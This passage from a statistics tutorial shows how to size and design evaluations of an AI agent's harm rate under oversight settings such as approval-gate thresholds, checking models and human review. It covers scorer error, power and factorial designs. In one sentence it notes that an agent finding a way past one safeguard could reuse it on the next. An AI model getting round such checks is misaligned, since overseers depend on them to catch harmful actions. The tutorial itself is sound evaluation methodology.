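The engineers can read 200 transcripts in the pilot, but the full sweep will produce too many to read, so the company will depend on the automatic scorer. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged.

Let the true harm rate be *p*. Harmful runs make up a share *p* of the total, and the scorer flags them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. Harmless runs make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and the scorer wrongly flags them at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

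observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − (1 − specificity))/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and the true harm rate is 1%. Of 1,000 runs, 10 are harmful and the scorer flags 9 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless runs. The observed rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false. Even if the agent never caused harm, the observed rate would be 2%. At a true rate of 10%, only about one flag in six would be false.

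The formula recovers the true rate of 1% only if the evaluator knows the specificity precisely. An evaluator who assumed a specificity of 99% would calculate a harm rate of 2.1%, and one who assumed 97% would calculate a rate slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would change the answer only from 1% to 1.1%.

Evaluators usually estimate a scorer's sensitivity and specificity from a small sample that people have labelled. In the pilot, the scorer flags 18 of the 20 harmful runs and 4 of the 180 harmless ones. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 90%, with a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%, and the estimated specificity is 97.8%, with an interval of 94.4% to 99.1%.

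Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to include this uncertainty when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the scorer labels 1,000 new runs of one configuration, and the company wants to show that its harm rate is below 5%. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the scorer would flag about 6.6% of the runs. To keep the risk of wrongly approving the configuration at about 5%, the observed rate has to be lower than that by 1.645 standard errors. The variance has three parts, where *f* is the 6.6% and *L* is the 5% limit:

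- *f*(1 − *f*)/1,000, from the new runs, or 0.00006
- *L*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/20, from the harmful labelled runs, or 0.00001
- (1 − *L*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/180, from the harmless labelled runs, or 0.00011.

The observed rate therefore has to be below 4.4%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 2.5%. If the company knew the scorer's error rates exactly, an observed rate below 5.3% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap". Scoring more runs automatically would hardly reduce it, since even a million such runs would raise the threshold only to 4.8%. The company would gain more by labelling more harmless runs. The calculation treats the runs as independent and relies on approximations that can fail when harmful runs are very rare.

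Using the scorer in this way may be worse than ignoring it. Feng and colleagues derive when their test does better than one based on the human labels alone, assuming that the labelled runs come from the configuration under test. For their test to do better with a 5% limit, a true harm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the scorer needs a specificity of about 99.5%, which the company's scorer probably doesn't have. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the scorer's average by the average difference between human and automatic labels, did better than their test in most of their experiments.

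When harm is rare, a simpler remedy is to have an engineer who does not know the configuration read every flagged run, which in the example above means 29 transcripts out of 1,000. This removes nearly all the false flags. The evaluator still needs a sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many harmful ones the scorer missed.

Asking the same scorer several times is a poor substitute for human labels, because the scorer tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested a binomial model that treated repeated judgements as independent. In all 42 settings, the binomial model's interval for the rate at which scorers accepted wrong answers did not contain the value estimated from human labels.

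Estimates of scorer noise depend on whether a study compares a scorer with itself or with other scorers. Kaplan had one model score the same replies twice, and attributed 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons to the scorer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models score 141 chatbot responses for safety, and attributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score to the choice of scorer. A scorer can be very consistent and still be wrong, and running more tasks does not reduce that error. In Messing's analysis, ignoring choices such as the scorer made the standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

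### Errors that differ between configurations

If the scorer makes the same errors under every configuration, comparisons remain fairly reliable. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a true fall from 10% to 5% appears as a fall from 10.8% to 6.4%. The measured effect is slightly smaller than the true one but has the same direction.

If the scorer's error rates differ between settings, they can create a false effect or reverse a real one. Suppose the written caution, setting D, makes the agent write more about the dangerous commands it has decided not to run, and the scorer sometimes mistakes these remarks for actions. The scorer's specificity falls from 98% to 94%. If the caution has no effect on behaviour, the observed harm rate still rises from 10.8% to 14.4%. If the caution reduces harm from 10% to 7%, the observed rate still rises from 10.8% to 11.9%, so the company would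 reject a setting that works.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) applied two widely used scorers to more than five million responses from models under attack. The gap between the two scorers' attack success rates varied by model, even among four models derived from the same original, and reached 24% for some. They recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand whenever researchers introduce a new attack or defence.

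For the company, that means checking runs from both levels of every setting, with the configuration hidden from whoever reads them. A hundred checks at each level would reveal a scorer that had stopped working but could easily miss the fall in specificity from 98% to 94%. With 100 harmless runs at each level, the expected result is 2 false flags against 6, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.28.

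## How many runs are needed

The number of runs needed depends on the noise, which the pilot measured, and on how small an effect the company needs to find. Power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if the effect is real. In the earlier example, where the strict threshold halved the harm rate from 10% to 5%, 50 runs at each level had a power of only 6%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one real effect in five. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size would detect with 80% power.

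### Comparing two harm rates

Suppose the evaluator runs each threshold *n* times, with a different task for every run, and the true harm rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The variances of the two measured rates add, so their difference has a standard error of √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*). The result is significant if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 20% of experiments, chance puts the measured difference more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. For a power of 80%, the true difference therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

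*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 10% and 5%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or 432 runs at each level. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and would need about 470.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Runs at each level | Cost of both levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 | $1,970 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | $4,320 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,211 | $32,110 |
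| 5% and 2.5% | 903 | $9,030 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | $23,160 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,671 | $46,710 |

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can solve the formula for the smallest detectable effect. With 50 runs at each level and a starting rate of 10%, even a threshold that eliminated harm would give a significant result only 38% of the time, so no reduction is detectable with 80% power. With 200 runs at each level, the smallest detectable reduction is about 7 percentage points, from 10% to 3%.

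Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that finding a 2-point difference between two coding agents takes about 9 passes through their 500 tasks with each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. They would have needed between 39 and 113 runs of each to tell the agents apart reliably. When three runs of one pairing were compared with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They measured a continuous score, which gives more information per run than a label of harmful or harmless.

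The evaluator should plan for the smallest effect that would change the company's decision, such as the smallest fall in harm that would justify the extra approvals. The plan should not rely on the effect seen in a pilot, because pilots are too small to estimate it reliably. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical pilot in which 94 of 100 treated patients and 90 of 100 untreated patients survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the true effect is 1 percentage point, a trial planned around the pilot's estimate would have a sixteenth of the patients it needs.

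### Running the same tasks under both configurations

The formula above assumes that each threshold gets its own tasks. Sharing tasks reduces the noise, as noted earlier, provided that the evaluator analyses the difference on each task. If *A* and *B* are the outcomes of the two configurations on the same task, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

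The covariance is positive when both configurations tend to cause harm on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this analysis for language model evaluations, along with a formula for planning them. If the evaluator runs each task *K* times under each configuration, and *δ* is the true difference in harm rates, then

number of tasks = 7.85 × (between-task variance + within-task variance/*K*)/*δ*²,

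where both variances are those of the difference.

In the earlier example, where the strict threshold halved the risk on a fifth of the tasks and the agent never caused harm on the rest, these variances were 0.01 and 0.0875. If the company runs each task once under each threshold, it needs 307 tasks. This takes 614 runs instead of 864 and saves $1,250. In a typical experiment of this size, the agent would cause harm under only the lenient threshold on about 23 tasks, and under only the strict one on about 8. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts and ignores the tasks on which the thresholds agree, gives a p-value of 0.01.

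Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed. With four runs of each task under each threshold, 101 tasks are enough, although the total number of runs rises to 808. If the company had to write every task at $100 each, the total cost would fall from about $33,800 to $14,100.

Miller's worked examples use assumed variances, while Wang measured them for many pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance of one model's score alone and about half the variance of an unpaired difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models had to be at least about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Pairing will save fewer runs if an agent's harms are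 mostly unpredictable rather than concentrated on particular tasks.

### What clustering costs

Clustering multiplied the pilot's variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the intraclass correlation, where *m* is the number of runs in each cluster. This factor is called the design effect, and it also multiplies the number of runs needed. The pilot's design effect was about 2.5, so if the company used separate tasks for each threshold, it would need about 1,070 runs at each level instead of 432. The correlation between paired differences is much lower, at 0.10 in the example above, so four runs per task raise the number of runs needed by a factor of only 1.3.

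Different tasks can also form clusters, for instance when several use the same code repository, and this is easier to overlook. Miller compared standard errors that allow for clusters with those that ignore them, using results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that ignored clusters. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the benchmark's 2,500 questions give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05 and the design effect about 9.

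### Why interactions need more runs

The company also wants to know whether the effect of the alert threshold (A) depends on how many escalated actions a person reads in full (C). Suppose a sweep divides *N* runs equally among the four combinations of A and C, and each run's result has variance *v*. The main effect of A is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 runs each, so its variance is 2*v*/(*N*/2), or 4*v*/*N*. The interaction is the effect of A at one level of C minus its effect at the other. It combines four averages of *N*/4 runs each, so its variance is 4*v*/(*N*/4), or 16*v*/*N*.

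The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many runs, and detecting one that is half as large takes sixteen times as many. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman treats half the size as a reasonable assumption. Some textbooks define an interaction as half of this difference, which gives it the same standard error as a main effect but also halves the effect to be detected, so the number of runs needed is the same.

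In the running example, detecting a 5-point main effect takes 864 runs in total and costs $4,320. Suppose the strict threshold reduces harm by 7.5 points when a person reads a quarter of the escalated actions and by 2.5 points when they read all of them. Detecting this 5-point interaction would take about 3,450 runs and cost about $17,300. A 2.5-point interaction would take about 13,800 runs and cost about $69,000. These figures assume equal numbers of runs in the four combinations. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the smallest group largely determines the precision of an interaction, so the same total number of runs would give a less precise estimate if one combination had few of them.

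A sweep sized to detect main effects will therefore miss most interactions, and the evaluator can't assume they are absent. Jerzy Neyman raised this objection to factorial experiments in 1935, according to the historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026). In his example, the interaction was real but not statistically significant, and the effects of the individual treatments differed considerably from the main effects.

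### Intervals for small counts

The formulas so far treat measured rates as normally distributed, which works badly when harm is rare. Suppose the true harm rate is 1% and the evaluator makes 100 runs. In 37% of such experiments, no run will cause harm, and the textbook 95% interval will shrink to the single point 0%. Mainly for this reason, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

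The Wilson interval and two others avoid this problem. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. It contains every rate at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one and the probability of a count at or above it are both at least 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then *h* harms in *n* runs give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *h* and 1 + *n* − *h*, and the interval is its middle 95%.

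| Interval | No harms in 50 runs | 2 harms in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Exact | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Bayesian | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs of an agent, but with so few runs the interval can be too wide to be useful. If none of the three runs causes harm, for example, it extends from 0% to 56%.

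All three methods assume independent runs. For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues got accurate results in small samples only from a Bayesian model that included the clusters. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found a simpler correction, which divides the sample size by the design effect and replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number that depends on the number of clusters. For the pilot's 20 harms in 200 runs, the ordinary Wilson interval is 6.6% to 14.9%. Dividing the sample size by the design effect widens it to between 5.2% and 18.4%.

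### Showing that harm is rare

A customer might ask the company to show that the harm rate is below 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no harms in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 299 runs without harm, which cost $1,495, the bound is 1%. A bound ten times lower needs about ten times as many runs, so 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without harm (about $15,000) and 0.01% takes 29,956 (about $150,000). Sixteen runs without harm show only that the failure rate is probably below 17%, according to the documentation for *evalpower*, a software package for these calculations.

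The exact method is the better choice for this purpose, even though it is conservative elsewhere. For 299 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.90%. But an agent with that harm rate would complete 299 runs without harm 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% the evaluator meant to allow.

A configuration has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One with a true harm rate of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a harm only 22% of the time. The evaluator could instead plan for 473 runs and allow one harm, which also gives a bound of 1%, but has to choose between the two tests in advance.

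### Estimating events too rare to count

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate rare failure rates without hundreds of thousands of runs by making the failure more common in a controlled way. In their main example, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens securely. Both the original model and the trained one failed so rarely that 2,000 runs usually produced no failures.

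ALE calculates how the training changed the probability of each next token, then pushes the probabilities in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures are frequent. It chooses how far to push by measuring the overall change in the model's behaviour, which requires no labelled outputs. Of the 1,024 outputs then labelled from this amplified model, 124 were failures. ALE uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification. It assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line as amplification changes, and extends that line back to the original and trained models.

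Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. One of the other four was about eight times too low, which could be a serious error in a safety test. They tested only short pieces of code from a single model family. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both models, which customers of a commercial provider don't usually get. It measures the effect of training rather than of an approval gate, so the company could not use it to compare alert thresholds.

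Another approach divides a harmful task into steps and tests each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published evaluation in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four steps. If the agent has to pass all four in order, its probability of completing the task is the product of its probabilities of passing each step. The 40 failures then give an upper bound of about 1 in 16,600 on the probability of one uninterrupted success, at 97.5% confidence. Getting the same bound by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures.

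The risk over many attempts depends on whether each failure sends the agent back to the start. If it does, the 40 results show that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they show this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this assumption, which fails if, for example, an agent that finds a way past one safeguard can use it on the next. The method is also of little use for harms that take a single command, such as deleting a branch.

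### Power by simulation

The evaluator can use simulation to estimate the power of a sweep with several settings, repeated tasks and unequal groups, which no simple formula covers. They assume a harm rate for each task under each configuration, generate an artificial set of results from those rates, and run the planned analysis on it. They repeat the generation and analysis 1,000 times, and the share of repetitions that give a significant result is the estimated power. If the true power is 80%, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

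*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used the R package simr to estimate power by simulation for an experiment on whether the layout of an instruction file affects how well Claude Code follows it. With 50 runs per condition, the power to find a 10-point change was 99% for a contradictory instruction and for the position of the instruction, 82% for splitting the file, and 70% for the file's length. Length had four levels, so its test had to allow for more patterns of results than a comparison of two levels. The simulation was based on data from the main experiment, whereas an evaluator planning a sweep would use data from a pilot.

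For simpler comparisons, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python package that offers both the two-proportion formula and a simulation that accounts for shared task difficulty. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so the evaluator should repeat it with a smaller effect and with a higher correlation between runs of the same task.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose the company has $7,000 for the evaluation and already has enough test tasks. The pilot cost $1,000, which leaves enough money for 1,200 runs, divided between the sweep and the confirmation runs. The table compares three ways to divide them. In the sweep, each setting is at one level in half of the runs and at the other level in the rest. Each confirmation run uses a different task, and the evaluator tests the harm rate against the 5% limit with the exact method.

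| Sweep runs | Confirmation runs | Power to tell 10% from 5% in the sweep | Chance of confirming a configuration with a true harm rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 120 | 88% | 31% |
| 960 | 240 | 84% | 79% |
| 600 | 600 | 65% | 99% |

The evaluator chooses the middle option. The company has 720 tasks and reserves a third of them for confirmation, so the sweep can run each of the other 480 twice. If a task's two runs use opposite levels of a setting, pairing them raises the power for that setting to about 94%, or 82% after correcting for the plan's five confirmatory tests.

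These figures are optimistic if several settings reduce harm. The runs at the lenient threshold include some with the large checking model or the written caution, so their average harm rate might be 7% rather than 10%. An unpaired test would then have only 68% power to detect a halving, from 7% to 3.5%.

The interaction between A and C is harder to detect. With 960 runs, the smallest detectable interaction is about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the starting harm rate. The sweep could detect it only if the strict threshold removed almost all harm at one level of C and almost none at the other. The evaluator keeps the test in the plan but notes that a non-significant result will not count as evidence that A and C act separately.

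The chosen configuration passes if no more than 6 of the 240 confirmation runs are harmful. The engineers can read all 240 transcripts, so the automatic scorer's errors do not affect the result. A configuration with a true harm rate of 5% would pass about 4% of the time. One with a true rate of 3% meets the limit but would pass only 42% of the time.

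## Choosing which combinations of settings to run

The company can do 960 runs in its sweep, divided among all sixteen configurations or only some of them. That choice determines which effects the company can identify from the data.

### Changing one setting at a time

A design that varies all four settings together can tell a harm rate of 10% from one of 5% with about 860 runs, or $4,300, provided that the interactions are small. Changing one setting at a time, and putting each back before changing the next, takes 2,150 runs, or $10,750, for the same precision. This plan needs about 430 runs for each of five configurations: the starting one and one for each changed setting. It takes more runs because each run under the strict threshold, for example, provides no information about the checking model, the reviewer or the written caution. Every comparison uses the starting configuration, so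 the evaluator could give it extra runs, but this only reduces the total to about 1,940.

The plan also misses settings that work well only together. Suppose the strict threshold alone reduces the harm rate from 10% to 9%, because the person reads only summaries of the extra escalated actions and approves most of them. Reading every escalated action in full, but with the lenient threshold, also reduces it to 9%, because that threshold escalates few of the harmful actions. Together the two settings reduce it to 3%. An evaluator who changed one setting at a time would measure two one-point reductions, too small to detect, and would probably drop both settings.

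The opposite mistake is to assume that settings which help separately will also help together. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and Liu scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. The bare model averaged 0.047. Every component except planning raised the score when added alone, so an evaluator testing one at a time might have kept the other four. That combination scored 0.213, lower than the 0.284 for tools alone.

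The measured effect of a setting can also depend on the combination the evaluator starts from. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They varied three tools: search, compiler feedback and a specialised translation model. Adding search to a model with no tools raised the share of faithful translations by 13 percentage points, from 19.75% to 33%. Removing search from the agent with all three tools lowered that share by less than 2 points. An evaluator who ran only one of these comparisons would have concluded that search was either valuable or nearly useless, depending on which one they ran.

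A better version of the plan keeps each change that helps before trying the next. In Liu's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this search can reach the best combination. Accuracy is 22% with tools alone, rises to 33% when reflection is added, and rises to 43% when structured reasoning is added as well. These scores contradict Liu, who argues that this version fails too and cites GSM8K as a case where the search stops at tools alone. The search would still fail in the threshold example above, where neither change helps enough on its own for the evaluator to keep it.

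### The full factorial

A full factorial design runs every combination of levels. For the company, this means 60 runs of each configuration. Statisticians code the two levels of each setting as −1 and +1. Here −1 is the starting level, so the starting configuration is (−1, −1, −1, −1).

The main effect of A is the average harm rate of the eight configurations with A = +1, minus the average of the eight with A = −1. In symbols,

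effect of A = (2/16) × the sum of *x*ₐ*y* over the sixteen configurations,

where *y* is a configuration's measured harm rate and *x*ₐ is its code for A. The effect of B uses the same sixteen harm rates with different signs, as do those of C and D, so every run contributes to all four estimates. The effects do not contaminate each other, because the design is balanced. Of the eight configurations with the strict threshold, four have the large checking model and four the small one, and the same is true of the eight with the lenient threshold. Any benefit of the large model therefore lowers both averages equally and cancels out.

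The evaluator codes an interaction by multiplying the columns of the settings involved. The AC column is +1 when A and C are both at their starting levels or both at their other levels, and −1 otherwise. The average result where this column is +1, minus the average where it is −1, is half the interaction as defined earlier, so the evaluator doubles it. Sixteen configurations are enough to estimate the overall average, four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction.

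Zhang and colleagues used a full factorial of their three tools, so they could measure the effect of search with and without compiler feedback. Search added 12.4 points on average without the feedback and 1.2 points with it, so its main effect of 6.8 points describes neither case well. However, the configuration with no tools was a single attempt by the model rather than an agent working in steps, so comparisons with it combine the effect of a tool with the effect of having several steps. They also could not tell whether the specialised translation model helped or hurt, as its estimated effect was 0.9 points with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 4.0.

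Running every combination may still not provide enough data to estimate interactions well. Liu fitted one model with a separate effect for each component, and another that added the ten pairwise interactions. To compare them, Liu left out each configuration in turn and predicted its score from the other 31. The simpler model explained 87% of the variation in the left-out scores, and the pairwise model only 75%. The pairwise model was partly fitting noise because it had to estimate 16 quantities from 32 scores.

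Liu concludes that developers can judge each component separately, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Tools alone account for about 86% of the variation between the 32 scores, partly because the tools component included the command for submitting an answer, so any model without it was bound to do badly. The pattern among the remaining differences is much less clear. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.07, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.09. None of the 20 largest reversals or changes of this kind that Liu examined was statistically significant by itself after correction for multiple tests, so the experiment could show that tools mattered but not whether these reversals were real.

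Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran a smaller factorial experiment that is closer to the company's question. An AI system carried out social science studies, with or without three points at which a person had to approve the work. The data processing used either fixed code or code written by the model. They ran each of the four combinations ten times on each of two datasets.

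| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 runs failed (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

On average, fixed code reduced failures by 30 points and human approval reduced them by 20. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for fixed code but about 0.12 for human approval, so this experiment alone does not establish that approval helped. The experiment also did not count a run as a failure if the person stopped it, which favours approval.

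Removing both features raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, more than the 40-point sum of removing each alone (15 and 25). Zhu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the two features being complementary. However, in the same data, approval prevented 25 failures per hundred runs when the model wrote the code and only 15 when the code was fixed, so each feature did less when the other was present. The estimated interaction is 10 points with a standard error of about 21, which is too imprecise to establish how the features interact. The interaction would have had to be nearly 60 points to be detectable with 80% power. Zhu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

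### Running half of the combinations

The number of configurations doubles with each two-level setting, so eight settings give 256. A fractional factorial design is a balanced selection of them. To choose half of the company's sixteen configurations, the evaluator writes out all eight combinations of A, B and C, then sets D in each to the product of the other three codes (D = ABC). This is called a 2⁴⁻¹ design. The table shows its eight configurations, with invented results from 120 runs of each.

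| Configuration | A | B | C | D = ABC | Harmful runs out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 12 |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 2 |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 11 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 3 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 6 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 8 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 7 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 7 |

The four configurations with the strict threshold had 2 + 3 + 8 + 7 = 20 harmful runs out of 480, or 4.2%. The four with the lenient threshold had 12 + 11 + 6 + 7 = 36, or 7.5%. The estimated effect of A is therefore a reduction of 3.3 percentage points.

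The disadvantage is that some effects can no longer be separated, which is called confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example with four runs of a chemical process. The temperature is 250° whenever the catalyst is 1.0% and 200° whenever it is 1.5%, so any change in yield could come from either.

Multiplying columns together shows which effects are confounded in the half fraction. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D therefore gives I = ABCD, the defining relation. Multiplying the defining relation by A gives A = BCD, so the column for A is identical to the column for the three-way interaction of B, C and D, and the 3.3-point reduction is the sum of the two effects. Multiplying it by AB gives AB = CD, and in the same way AC = BD and AD = BC, so each two-way interaction is confounded with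 another.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the effect of the strict threshold (A) depends on how much the person reads (C). Configurations 1, 3, 6 and 8, which have a plus sign in the AC column, had 38 harmful runs, and the others had 18. The difference is 4.2 points, and doubling it gives an interaction of 8.3 points. If this is the AC interaction, the strict threshold reduces harm by 7.5 points when the person reads a quarter of the escalated actions in full, but doesn't reduce it when they read all of them, perhaps because the person tires. If it is the BD interaction, the large checking model reduces harm without the written caution and increases it with the caution. The first explanation is more plausible, but the evaluator can't confirm it from these eight configurations.

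Two new configurations can distinguish the BD interaction from the AC interaction. The first changes only the strict threshold from the starting configuration, and the second changes only the reading share. If the interaction is BD and C has no effect, the first should match configuration 6, with about 8 harmful runs in 120, and the second should match configuration 1, with about 12. If the interaction is AC, and B and D have no effect, the first should match configurations 2 and 4, with 2 or 3 harmful runs, and the second should match configurations 5 and 7, with 6 or 7. The evaluator runs each new configuration 120 times, for $1,200, and counts 3 and 7 harmful runs, which strongly favours AC. The evaluator should rerun configuration 1 alongside the new ones, in case the model or the machines have changed since the sweep.

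More runs of the original eight configurations would not have helped. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a half fraction to test five changes to the design and training of a small language model, running 16 of the 32 combinations twice each. The largest interaction was nearly the same size both times, which showed that it was not noise, but the repeats could not show whether it came from one pair of changes or from the other three acting together. Sengupta also points out that an estimate can be small because two large confounded effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

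Running only a fraction of the configurations doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision. Eight configurations with 120 runs each give the same precision for main effects as sixteen with 60 runs each, and both designs cost $4,800. A fraction is worthwhile when each configuration takes a lot of work or money to set up, or when there are too many to manage. The company changes its settings in software, so it should run all sixteen and avoid the confounding.

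### Resolution and screening designs

The resolution of a fraction describes how serious the confounding is. It is the number of letters in the defining relation, or in its shortest part if it has several, written as a Roman numeral. The company's half fraction has I = ABCD, so its resolution is IV. To see which effects are confounded, *Design Resolution* suggests holding up as many fingers as the resolution and splitting them into two groups. Four fingers split into one and three, or two and two, so main effects are confounded with three-way interactions, and two-way interactions with each other.

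| Resolution | Main effects are confounded with | Two-way interactions are confounded with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions | main effects | 7 settings in 8 configurations |
| IV | three-way interactions | other two-way interactions | 4 settings in 8 configurations |
| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | 5 settings in 16 configurations |

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same 2⁴⁻¹ design on a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. They tested four additions to the agent: document retrieval, a written memory of useful conventions, an optional file checker, and a check that the agent had to pass before finishing. They ran each of the eight configurations three times on 17 tasks and scored the files from 0 to 1 by similarity to a correct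 version. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037, and the other three effects were no larger than 0.011. The spread between repeated runs implies a standard error of about 0.009, so the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.026.

The design's eight configurations were the agent with no additions, the six pairs, and all four together, so Ho and colleagues never tested any addition by itself. They also ran one configuration with three additions, and two with instructions that an AI system had rewritten. The additions helped most on a harder set of tasks, where they raised the score from 0.720 to as much as 0.789. But Ho and colleagues tested only some of the configurations on those tasks, none of which included retrieval, and the factorial design on the easier tasks could not show which addition was responsible for the gain.

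Their test on another simulator, LAMMPS, shows why balance is valuable. They ran six configurations for each of two models, and five of the six included the memory. For one model, they estimated that memory added 2.13 points on a ten-point scale by comparing the average of those five configurations with the result for the agent with no additions. But each of the five also had retrieval or the final check, so some or all of the gain could have come from those.

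When there are many candidate settings, evaluators often begin with a screening design to find the few that matter. One type, the Plackett–Burman design, uses a multiple of four configurations. Twelve configurations can test up to eleven settings, according to pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, but main effects are heavily confounded with two-way interactions. In the twelve-configuration design, a third of each two-way interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimated effect of every setting outside the pair. A moderate interaction can therefore make several useless settings look slightly helpful.

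Definitive screening designs give each setting three levels and need just over two configurations per setting, for example 13 for six settings. Most of the configurations come in pairs. Within a pair, one setting stays at its middle level and every other setting switches from one extreme to the other. One more configuration puts every setting at its middle level. Because of the pairing, two-way interactions do not affect the estimates of main effects, though they are still partly confounded with each other. The middle levels show whether an effect is curved. These designs suit numerical settings, such as an alert threshold of 50, 65 or 80, better than the written caution, which has no natural middle level.

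### When few settings matter

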